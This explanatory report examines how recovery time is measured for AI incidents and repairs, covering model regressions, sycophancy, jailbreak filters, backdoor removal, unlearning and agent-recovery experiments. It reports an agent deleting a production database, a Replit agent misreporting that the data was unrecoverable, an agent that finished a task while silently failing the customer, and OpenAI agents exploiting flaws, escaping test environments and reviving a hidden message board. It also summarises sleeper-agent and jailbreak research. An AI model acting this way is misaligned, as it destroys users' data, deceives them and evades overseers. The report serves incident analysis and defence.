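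A security team that times incidents up to containment would record an even shorter recovery time, because the agent finished deleting after nine seconds and there was nothing left to stop. This incident would then have the fastest recovery of those covered here, even though it lost the most data. The time would be much longer if the team also counted the harm that followed, since on Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

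Claude Code's MTTR depends on whether the three changes count as one incident or three. Separately, they lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, which gives an MTTR of just under 18 days. Users experienced them as a single incident, which lasted 47 days. None of the changes was active between 10 and 16 April, so a third approach would count only the 41 days on which something was wrong. It is also debatable whether the first change was a failure. Anthropic made it deliberately, to stop the tool from thinking for so long that it seemed frozen, and told users about it. Anthropic's tests had shown that the change made the tool slightly less intelligent but much faster, and it became an incident only when Anthropic decided that this was the wrong tradeoff.

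Detection is just as hard to date. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good. If detection means somebody noticed something, it came before the onset, and the time to detect is negative. If it means the company accepted there was a problem, it came about three days after the release began.

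A company can declare recovery too early for the declaration to be a reliable end point, although its timestamp makes it convenient to use. Anthropic marked two bugs as resolved at 00:15 UTC on 9 September 2025 on its incident status page, *Model output quality* (2025). On 12 September it found that the second bug also affected an older model, Opus 3, and rolled that back too. The fix for the first bug was still reaching some servers until 16 September. Measuring to the first declaration would have given a recovery time of 35 days for that bug instead of 42.

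Reported recovery times also grow as a company learns more. Willison (2025), a software developer, noted that Anthropic had earlier reported a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1. This was probably the stray-character bug, which affected those two models from 25 to 28 August. The later postmortem showed that the same bug stayed in Sonnet 4 until 2 September, so the incident lasted eight days.

It is unclear whether the Grok incident was over when xAI said it was. On 12 July, the day after the declared repair, xAI's owner Elon Musk posted that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because too much of it came from the underlying model, according to Maginative (2025), an AI news site. On 15 July xAI changed the prompts of its newer model, Grok 4, to fix another problem. Willison recorded that when users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found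 a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler" in the earlier episode. This could reasonably count as a new incident because the model and the mechanism were both different, but it was caused by material the first failure had left on the web, which switching Grok off for a while did not remove. If recovery were measured up to this second repair, it would have taken about eight days instead of 16 hours.

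### What delayed recovery

In the two Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before anyone knew what was wrong. Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late August. A fault in 0.8% of requests barely changes the total number of complaints. It was still serious for some users, because the system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Unlike the timeouts at Microsoft, the worse answers produced no error codes that could have alerted engineers sooner.

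The companies tested their models, but the tests missed the faults. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Those users liked the new version, as one would expect from a model that flatters people, so the fault looked like an improvement. More data on what users liked would not have shortened this incident. OpenAI also suspects that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the sycophancy.

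Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss the damage. Anthropic had this problem in 2025 and promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. Six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems Claude Code users were describing. Anthropic had spent several weeks testing the instruction to write short answers and had seen no decline. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction. Drops of that size are easy to miss. To reliably distinguish a model that solves 70% of its tasks from one that solves 67%, a team needs to run about 3,800 tasks on each version.

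Many of Anthropic's staff were using different versions of Claude Code from the public one (InfoQ, 2026), so they may have been less likely to notice problems that the tests missed. A user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions by the tool, and found that it had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match. Records like these help to time an incident because they show more precisely than complaints when the behaviour changed.

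Overlapping causes slowed diagnosis in both cases. Several faults affected different models at different times, so users' reports contradicted each other and the decline looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic didn't connect them with a seemingly routine change to traffic sharing made that day. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden one of the other bugs for months, until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. In 2026, two unrelated experiments hid the Claude Code memory bug, and investigators took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

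Gradual releases also delay the end of an incident. Companies use them so that a new fault reaches few people at first, but repairs released this way also take time to reach everyone. OpenAI spread its rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Anthropic needed 12 days to bring its routing fix to its own platforms and Google's cloud, and was still working on Amazon's when it published the postmortem. The harm from such delays depends on how many requests are still affected. Misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4's traffic on Amazon's cloud, compared with 16% in the worst hour on Anthropic's own service, so the last days of that recovery produced far fewer bad answers than the first days of September.

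PocketOS, by contrast, lost time because everyone thought the data was gone for good. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older API that deleted data immediately. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also kept disaster backups at another site. But the deletion made these backups look unavailable in the interface, and more than 30 hours later Railway still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible. The restoration took half an hour, so nearly all of the two days went on finding out that a copy existed and reaching someone who could use it. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. If a deletion is irreversible, recovery time can be measured only for the service, because the data never comes back.

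Measuring recovery time from the break-in can leave out weeks in which a company missed or failed to act on warnings. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported for Axios that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs weeks earlier that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, before the intrusion, an unauthorised message board among the agents reappeared after being wiped.

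### What public databases record

Public incident databases don't have enough information on PocketOS to calculate a recovery time. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists only one date for the case, 24 April 2026. Its short description includes Railway's help in recovering the data but not the date of recovery.

The OECD's incident monitor does give a duration, but the figure is misleading. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a "30-hour outage" in a summary that the site labels as AI-generated. The number seems to come from Crane's post, which Crane wrote 30 hours into the incident. PocketOS was already running again by then, on old data, so the outage was shorter than 30 hours. The current data was still missing, so recovering it took longer. The summary presents 30 hours as a finished duration, though for the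 data it was censored, meaning that the incident was still open when the time was recorded. Researchers collecting durations from such summaries would need to trace each one back to its source.

The published cases are also a biased sample. All five became public after people outside the company had noticed the failure, and a company that catches a fault within an hour has little reason to write a postmortem. This makes behavioural recovery look slower than it usually is. Faults that nobody notices have the opposite effect, because they can last for years and never enter the sample. Companies also choose how much to publish. Anthropic said it doesn't normally share as much technical detail as it did in 2025. Without that detail, the recorded recovery time for the first bug would have been 30 days, the figure from Anthropic's status page, instead of 42.

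The number of unpublished cases may be very large. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Many may be trivial, and those in test environments may not have harmed anyone. But if one in a thousand was a real incident with a start and an end, the two companies would have dozens of recovery times, several times as many as the five reconstructed here.

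## How fast does each kind of repair work, and does it last?

The quickest repair is to remove whatever the system is using to do harm. CoSAI recommends disabling an agent's tools, clearing the memory of a chatbot that stores past conversations, and quarantining the documents of a system that looks things up before answering. Because containment can destroy evidence, it also recommends first copying the model's weights and the state of its search index.

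Switching something off only contains the problem. The refund assistant stops giving wrong advice about refunds because it no longer discusses them. How long this takes depends mostly on how many ways the system can act. An agent may hold separate credentials for email, a code repository and a payment service, and cancelling one leaves it free to use the others. *The AI incident recovery readiness audit* (2026), a guide from the security consultancy RockCyber, therefore proposes measuring "time-to-revoke", which runs from detection until the agent provably can't act through any of its tools. A team that stops timing when it presses the off switch may record containment too early.

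### Rollback and what it leaves behind

Rolling back to a known-good version also restores service. *The AI Rollback Ritual*, a software blog post on tianpan.co, describes the steps for a company that builds on another firm's model. The company keeps the model's version number as a setting and stores its prompts outside the application's code, so it can roll back without a software release. It tests the old version on a fixed set of cases, typically about 500 to begin with, then sends it 10% of traffic for 30 minutes before switching everyone over.

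Switching back to an earlier version takes moments, and checking that version takes most of the time. The check protects against returning to one that already had the fault, but a test of 500 cases can detect only a frequent fault. If none of the cases shows a violation, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, three times the limit set earlier for the refund assistant.

A company that calls a provider's model by a general name gets whichever version the provider currently serves, so after a bad update it can't roll back and has to wait for the provider to fix it. Requesting a dated version avoids this for as long as the provider keeps offering that version. Under CoSAI's division of duties, the provider is responsible for the base model's robustness and safety training, and the customer is responsible for prompts, application filters and detecting incidents. Part of a customer's recovery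 time may therefore depend entirely on the provider.

Restoring an agent also doesn't reverse what it has done. It may have sent emails, changed customer records and moved money, all in separate systems with no shared undo function, so people have to reverse each action individually, and they can't unsend an email that a customer has read. The agent's account of the damage may also be wrong. RockCyber describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database and told the user that the data was unrecoverable, but the user then recovered it.

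Data that the agent saved can restart the failure after a rollback. If the agent saved a false customer instruction to its memory, the known-good version will read that instruction and may act on it. A document planted in a search index can cause the same problem. According to RockCyber, companies generally have no earlier version of these stores to restore and no record of where each entry came from. Without that record, a team that discovers one bad document can't find everything the agent derived from it, so it must either wipe the whole store or risk leaving some of the damage.

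After a developer publishes a model's weights, it also can't change the copies that customers run on their own machines, even by withdrawing the faulty version from its website. The developer may record recovery when it releases the corrected model, but each customer recovers only after installing it.

### Changing the prompt

A new system prompt can also take effect within minutes, and unlike switching off a feature, it leaves the service working. It is often the only way a provider's customer can change a model's behaviour without outside help. Here too, testing determines how long the repair takes. But the model keeps its old tendency, and the new instruction has to outweigh it in every conversation. xAI had this problem when it tried to repair Grok through its system prompt.

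An instruction forbidding a behaviour can even bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 on data that would normally give the model a Hitler persona. During training, they added a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, so that it would associate the persona with that instruction and not use it elsewhere. When tested without a system prompt, these models almost never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without the instruction. But the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates. The set-up was artificial, and results varied widely between training runs. Still, a team that adds a prompt forbidding a behaviour shouldn't assume that the behaviour will become less frequent.

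### Adding a filter

A filter is a separate, usually small model that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. To repair a failure this way, a team collects examples of it, generates similar ones, trains the filter on them, and checks that it still lets ordinary requests through. Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples a filter needs. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three language models. For each kind, they took one successful attack, had another language model write about 1,000 variations, and trained a filter on the results. The success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell more than 240-fold, and that of modified versions more than 15-fold. Without the variations, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with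 about 1.3% with all of them.

Peng and colleagues measured speed in examples rather than hours, and assumed that someone had already spotted the first attack. They also warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that another filter needed between 2 and 38 training updates, with a median of 2, to reach its best performance against a new attack. Neither result can be converted into a recovery time.

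*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives repair times for a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming a new threat and preparing examples. Software then generates some 4,000 training examples in 5 hours, checks them in 3 and retrains the filter in 6. The total is 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training. Sangfor's staff previously took 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand.

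Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. The repairs were effective but not perfect, with the filter catching 99% of requests for help with gambling, up from 43%. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, but they have released their test sets, so others can check how well a filter handles these threats.

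The 16 hours exclude the time before staff confirm a threat and the review before release. When monitoring software finds an unfamiliar type of harmful request in customers' traffic, it alerts staff only after grouping at least 30 similar conversations. At three such conversations a day, the alert would take ten days and full recovery about eleven. Detection also limited AdaptiveGuard. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six threats, it never adapted to two because the harmful requests looked like ordinary traffic and didn't trigger an update.

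An unchanged filter loses accuracy over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated between February and December 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because attackers had switched to new ones. Retraining the filter every week on its own past decisions cut the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1%. This method works only while attacks change gradually, since a filter that fails to recognise a completely new attack will label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label.

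Sangfor's filter kept its protection against older threats. On a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms, it scored 96.7 against the first of six threats right after it was updated to catch that threat, and 96.2 after five more updates. Each update retrains the filter from its original base on all the examples kept so far, which helps explain why new repairs didn't displace old ones. But these results cover only a few months and only threats the filter had already been exposed to.

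### Retraining

Retraining is meant to change the behaviour of the main model itself. The team assembles examples of good behaviour, trains the model further on them, and then tests everything the training might have affected. The training can be surprisingly short. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad data starts to misbehave much more widely. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A further 35 training steps, each with four examples of secure code, reduced the rate of these answers to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%.

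The repair was less complete in a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health examples seem to have suppressed the broader malicious behaviour without fully removing its cause. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of misalignment.

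Some of the speed in experiments like this may come from the test data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed enough to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. The researchers traced most of this effect to a difference in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, they could again push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. A team that sees an almost instant recovery should check whether the model has learned better behaviour or only a different style of answering.

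Dubiński and colleagues tested the same type of repair with far more data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer like code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original model gave none. A company that tested only the standard questions would have declared recovery, even though the rate with code formatting, while low, was twice the 0.2% limit used for the refund assistant.

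### Planted behaviour and removed knowledge

Some faults are harder to remove because an attacker designed them to stay hidden. In the best-known result, from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), planted behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger could survive several forms of safety training. Training against attacks could even teach the model to recognise its trigger better, instead of removing the behaviour. This account follows the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

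Huang and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. In 115 experiments on a small open model, they planted a backdoor and then tried to remove it without using knowledge of its trigger. They first trained a second, known backdoor into the model, then trained the model to ignore that one, hoping the original would disappear too. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In another 19%, the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action instead, and the remaining quarter kept some or all of their original effect. The second step removed almost all the surviving backdoors.

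Removal was less reliable when a model contained several backdoors, with the first step erasing only about 36% of them. Even when the researchers knew one trigger and trained directly against it, 8 of 60 measurements showed another backdoor still active. Signs of the original trigger also remained inside a repaired model whose answers looked normal. Nobody knows whether such traces make a relapse more likely, but they mean that normal answers don't prove complete removal.

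Repairs are more precise when the team knows what it is looking for. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to edit a model's weights directly, without training, when information about the trigger is available. Across six attacks and two model families, this method left fewer working backdoors than the methods it was compared with and did little damage to the models' other abilities. Time spent on diagnosis can therefore lead to a better repair, even though it lengthens recovery.

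Removed knowledge can return too. If a model reveals private or dangerous information, its developer can try unlearning, or training the model to behave as if it had never seen the material. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately a model handled such material. Accuracy was 78.9% before unlearning and fell by up to 21 percentage points afterward. After brief retraining on the removed material, it returned to about 77% with two of the methods tested. This is a worst case, because a developer is unlikely to retrain a model on that material deliberately.

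Ordinary maintenance can have a similar effect. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of ten invented authors and then trained it on harmless questions. Training on questions about other authors' names brought the forgotten names back, although none of those questions mentioned the ten authors. Questions about the ten authors' birthplaces or jobs had much less effect. Similar sentence structure mattered more than topic, so a developer can't make an update safe just by excluding the sensitive subject. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning made the repair considerably more durable.

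Companies often compress a model before deployment by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearning often changes the weights too little for the changes to survive this rounding, so the compressed model can go back to its old behaviour. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to 83% of the removed knowledge returned. Both papers propose concentrating the changes in fewer weights, so that each change is large enough to survive. A recovery test should use the compressed model that customers will receive.

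Sometimes a team can't confirm that a repair has worked. RockCyber recounts how Amazon found that an experimental recruiting model was marking down CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers removed the terms they knew about, couldn't establish that the model had no similar patterns, and abandoned the project. An incident like this reaches containment but never behavioural recovery, so it has no recovery time to include in an average.

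### One incident or two?

Suppose a team repairs the refund assistant in one hour. The same failure returns 240 hours after it first began, and the team fixes it for good an hour later. If the team counts the recurrence as a new incident, it has two incidents of one hour each. If it reopens the original incident, it has one that lasted 241 hours. It could also reopen the incident but count only the two hours in which the assistant was failing.

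| Rule | MTTR for this case | MTTR if the team also had nine other one-hour incidents | Availability over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a new incident | 1 hour | 1 hour | 99.7% |
| Reopen, count from first onset to final repair | 241 hours | 25 hours | 66.5% |
| Reopen, count only hours of failure | 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 99.7% |

Counting the second failure as a new incident makes some sense. If the assistant gave correct answers for ten days, customers weren't exposed to the failure during that time, and an availability of 66.5% is wrong. The team also responded quickly both times.

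This rule rewards shallow repairs. If one team applies a ten-minute fix every day for 30 days because the fault keeps returning, and another takes five hours to repair the same fault permanently, customers of both teams experience five hours of failure. The first team reports an MTTR of ten minutes and the second an MTTR of five hours, so the team with the worse repair appears 30 times faster.

Grading a sample of the answers from the ten days between the two failures should help the team decide whether the model ever recovered. If the violation rate was above the limit, perhaps only for an unusual kind of request, the model never recovered and the incident did last 241 hours. If the rate was within the limit, the model had recovered and something later undid the repair.

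Even in the second case, a one-hour recovery time is misleading if a routine update or compression caused the failure, because the repair could last only until the next release. Reopening the incident is therefore the better default for MTTR. The two hours of failure should be reported alongside the 241 hours, since they are the better guide to exposure and the right basis for availability.

Deciding whether to reopen an incident requires a definition of "the same failure". A practical definition is that the system breaks the same rule on the same kind of input, whatever the technical cause. A reworded jailbreak that gets past a repaired filter would then reopen the incident, while a new method of attack would start another. Without this distinction, a filter incident might never close, because attackers keep inventing new methods.

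The team also has to decide in advance how long an incident can be reopened. If failed repairs have a constant chance of breaking down each day and last ten days on average, a 30-day window will catch about 95% of them (1 − e⁻³). It would miss most of a slow decline like the one Piet and colleagues measured, which took months to become serious. Detecting that kind of decline requires regular testing. A longer window catches more recurrences but delays the final figure. With a 30-day window, the refund assistant's one-hour recovery would still have been provisional on day 10, when the team would have had to withdraw it.

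## How has recovery time been measured in AI agents?

Published incident reports rarely include the time a failure began. In an experiment, researchers can cause the fault themselves, so they know when it started and can log what the agent does next. Reported recovery times for agents range from under a millisecond to more than half a minute, partly because researchers start and stop timing at different points.

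### A recovery metric for groups of agents

The most detailed definition is in Barak Or's *MTTR-A*. It covers faults in which a group of agents keeps running but their reasoning drifts off the task, their memories stop matching or their coordination breaks down. For each fault, the system records the time t_f at which it detects the fault and the time t_r at which coherent reasoning returns. The recovery time ΔT also splits into three parts:

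ΔT = t_r − t_f = T_detect + T_decide + T_execute

Suppose a research agent starts retrieving irrelevant documents. Noticing this takes 0.5 seconds, deciding to repeat the search takes 0.1 seconds and repeating it takes 4 seconds, so recovery takes 4.6 seconds in total.

The two halves of the definition are inconsistent. If the clock starts when the system detects the fault, the total can't include the time spent on detection. In the example, the timestamps give 4.1 seconds and the sum gives 4.6. That half-second difference hardly matters, but for Anthropic's first bug of August 2025, starting the clock at detection would leave out about three weeks.

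Each agent's MTTR-A is the mean of its recovery times, and the system's MTTR-A is the mean of the agents' means. This gives every agent equal weight, however often it fails. If one agent recovers 99 times in 1 second each and another recovers once in 101 seconds, the system's MTTR-A is 51 seconds, although the average recovery took 2 seconds. A variant, MedTTR-A, is the median of all recovery times across the agents, which is 1 second in this example. It is meant to keep a few slow recoveries, such as those that wait for a person's approval, from dominating the result.

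A further measure, the normalised recovery ratio, compares recovery time with the mean time between failures:

NRR = 1 − MTTR / MTBF

The paper proves that this ratio, 1 − MTTR / MTBF, never exceeds the system's uptime, meaning the long-run share of time for which it works. If a is MTTR / MTBF, the ratio is 1 − a and the availability formula gives an uptime of 1 / (1 + a). Since (1 + a)(1 − a) = 1 − a², which is at most 1, the ratio can't be larger than the uptime. The two are almost equal when recoveries are short compared with the time between failures. When recovery takes as long as the time between failures, the ratio is 0 and the true uptime is 50%. The proof is correct, but the bound has little practical use because anyone who knows MTTR and MTBF can calculate the uptime itself.

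### Two hundred simulated recoveries

To try out the metric, Barak Or built a three-step workflow in LangGraph, a framework for linking the steps of an agent's work, and ran it 200 times. The first step searched a collection of news articles for the one closest to a query, as measured by the cosine similarity between their numerical representations, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The second step flagged a fault if the similarity was below 0.6, and occasionally at random. The third step picked one of four remedies at random, with some more likely than others.

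| Remedy | Runs | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the tool | 42 | 4.46 s |
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.94 s |
| Return to an earlier state | 44 | 6.99 s |
| Ask a person to approve | 21 | 12.22 s |

Over all 200 runs the median was 6.21 seconds, and a tenth of the recoveries took longer than 10.73 seconds.

These times mostly reflect the delays that the experiment simulated for choosing and carrying out a remedy. Human approval was slowest because it had the longest simulated delay. No person approved anything, and a real reviewer would rarely answer within 12 seconds. The experiment also treated the system as recovered once the remedy had run, and the workflow has no later step that repeats the search to check whether the similarity has risen above 0.6.

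The runs in the table add up to 200, so every run had a fault. This is probably because a news archive is unlikely to contain a good match for queries such as "tool retries and backoff" and "mttra and mtbf calculation".

The paper reports 6.73 seconds between faults, which gives a recovery ratio of 1 − 6.21/6.73, or 0.077. It concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on correction, then puts the share at 10% in the next paragraph. But the ratio is a lower bound on the share of time the system works, so a value near zero is a bad result.

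The share of time the system spent recovering depends on what the 6.73 seconds cover. The paper's formula counts from one recovery to the next fault, which means the system worked for 6.73 seconds for every 6.21 seconds of recovery and was recovering 48% of the time. The paper's step-by-step procedure instead uses the intervals between faults, which include the recoveries, so recovery took up 6.21 of every 6.73 seconds, or 92%. The second reading fits the data better because the recovery times and the intervals have the same standard deviation, 2.14 seconds, as they would if each interval consisted of one recovery and about half a second of ordinary work.

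A second theorem adds a margin for variation in recovery times. It replaces the mean μ with μ + kσ, where σ is the standard deviation and k depends on how much confidence the user wants. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a recovery time R can lie far above its mean:

P(R ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 5%, so k = √(0.95/0.05), or 4.36. The paper inverts the fraction and uses √(0.05/0.95), or 0.23, which guarantees only 5% confidence. With the experiment's figures, and the median in place of the mean, the paper's constant gives a 95% limit of 6.7 seconds, even though a tenth of the recoveries took more than 10.73 seconds. The correct constant gives a limit of 15.5 seconds.

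Correcting the constant does not fix the theorem. The inequality limits the length of a single recovery, but uptime over months depends on the average length, which one slow recovery hardly changes. A team that has seen only a few recoveries is right to be unsure of its average, but that uncertainty shrinks as recoveries accumulate, while the theorem's margin stays the same size.

### Timing detection, repair and prevention separately

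*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) timed GPT-5 agents that had to repair actual changes to their test environments. In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a report on a computer's configuration, and the agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder.

AIR handles this with a rule that names the tool that triggers it, describes the incident in plain English and sets out the repair. Each time the agent uses the tool, it compares the description with the current state of the environment. If they match, it deletes the copied file, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and abandons the original task. It then writes a second rule that blocks any future plan to copy system files into user folders, a stage Xiao and colleagues call eradication.

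The researchers tested three kinds of agent on tasks designed to lead the agents into harm. One wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot, and one used a web browser.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Check | Response | Eradication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 where repair was possible | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
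| Household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

The check runs from the trigger until AIR detects an incident, and the response covers containment and repair. The check and response together took about 17 seconds for the coding agent, 31 for the robot and 38 for the browser agent. If recovery also includes writing the new rule, the totals are 67, 125 and 74 seconds, and the robot goes from second fastest to slowest. Xiao and colleagues report the stages separately, so readers can choose the end point that suits their question.

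The coding agent's perfect repair record covers only 7 of its 25 incident categories. The researchers considered repair inapplicable in the other 18 because the harm was irreversible, as when an agent posts sensitive files online. Even a successful repair restores only the environment. AIR ended the task, so the user who asked for the configuration report still doesn't have it.

Part of AIR's speed came from preparation. Without written repair instructions, the robot agent had to work out its own remedy. It took 29 seconds instead of 22 and succeeded 81% of the time instead of 92%, while the browser agent's success rate dropped from 98% to 77%. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, so the agents had instructions for every type of incident they met. A company would have to guess what its agents might do. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a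 few examples, detection fell from 96% to 85% for the coding agent and from 94% to 89% for the browser agent.

The checks also slow down work in which nothing goes wrong. Safe tasks took the robot agent 40 seconds instead of 27, and the browser agent 91 instead of 65. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, though the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks.

One part of the study comes close to measuring behavioural recovery. Xiao and colleagues ran 100 of the coding tasks three times, carrying the blocking rules from each round into the next. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Zero incidents in 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The agent also faced the same tasks each time, so the result is weak evidence about kinds of incident it hasn't encountered.

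### Failures that never end

An agent can sometimes recover from a tool failure by switching to another tool. For example, an email service might fail after a customer-support agent has paid out a refund but before it can send a confirmation. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) compares three designs for this kind of recovery.

The first design calls the model three to five times to recognise the failure, consider the alternatives and prepare a text message instead. The second follows a fallback that a programmer wrote in advance. The third is Bholani's router, which treats the tools as points on a map and assigns a weight to each connection between them. When a tool fails, the router sets the weight of its connections to infinity and uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, to look for the remaining path with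 the lowest total weight. It calls the model only if no path is left.

| Design | One failed tool | Several failed tools at once |
|---|---|---|
| Model replans | 1–2.5 s | 3–4 s for three |
| Fallback written in advance | about 10 ms | no recovery in some cases |
| Router | under 1 ms | under 1 ms if a path remains |

Bholani calculated replanning times from an assumed 300 to 500 milliseconds per model call, and all 19 test scenarios used mock tools and a mock model. Real models can be much slower. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), agents repaired the small programs that make up an online service, and the model's diagnosis, planning and verification alone took 13 seconds. The agent took 23 seconds to recover programs that an ordinary automatic restart brings back in about 10. For other programs, the agent's whole recovery took 73 seconds, about 2% less than the restart.

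The router's time includes only choosing a new path. Bholani estimates that calling the replacement tool takes another 50 to 2,000 milliseconds, and detecting that a tool has failed may require waiting for it to time out. A customer would not notice the difference between 10 milliseconds and less than one.

The more important difference is whether the agent recovers at all. In 3 of the 19 scenarios, the agent with prepared fallbacks failed without an error message. When email and text messages were both down, it paid the refund, told the customer nothing and finished as if the task were complete. Bholani describes the recovery time in such cases as "effectively infinite".

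Mean time to recovery (MTTR) has no finite value if it includes a failure from which the agent never recovers. Suppose an agent recovers from nine failures in 10 milliseconds each and never recovers from a tenth. Leaving out the tenth gives an MTTR of 10 milliseconds. Stopping the clock after an hour gives six minutes, and stopping it after a day gives 2.4 hours, so the result depends almost entirely on the cut-off. Leaving out failed recoveries also favors agents that give up on every difficult fault, because only their quick recoveries count toward the average.

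In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using computers and websites, such as typing a departure city into the address bar. They recorded when each error began, when the agent visibly recognised it, if it did, and when the agent had recovered from it. They measured time in steps, where one step is one action by the agent. The median recovery took two steps in the computer tasks and three in the web tasks, but the agents recovered from only 55% of their errors in the computer tasks and 33% in the web tasks.

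Median recovery time alone didn't distinguish the better models from the worse ones. In the computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%, but all three had a median recovery time of two steps on the tasks they had in common.

Duan and colleagues also found 172 recoveries, almost a quarter of the total, in which the agent never visibly recognised its error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product. Recovery time can't be measured from detection in these cases.

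Recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete tasks. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none.

### Other ways to score a recovery

Most established tests of agents weren't built to measure recovery. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists eight well-known tests and finds that none controls the type and persistence of faults in a way that isolates recovery. Several newer tests inject faults but score the outcome instead of the recovery time. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found that faulty tools cut agents' average score for completing tasks from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models they tested didn't keep a greater share of its score than the smaller one.

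*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery in a way that includes failures. It divides the smallest number of tool calls an agent needs to finish the task after a fault by the number it actually makes, then subtracts the result from 1 to get the recovery cost. An agent that needs three calls and makes six has a recovery cost of 0.5, and one that never finishes the task has a recovery cost of 1. The average can therefore include failed recoveries without becoming infinite. The drawback is that an average of 0.5 could come from an agent that always makes twice as many calls as necessary, or from one that recovers perfectly half the time and fails the other half.

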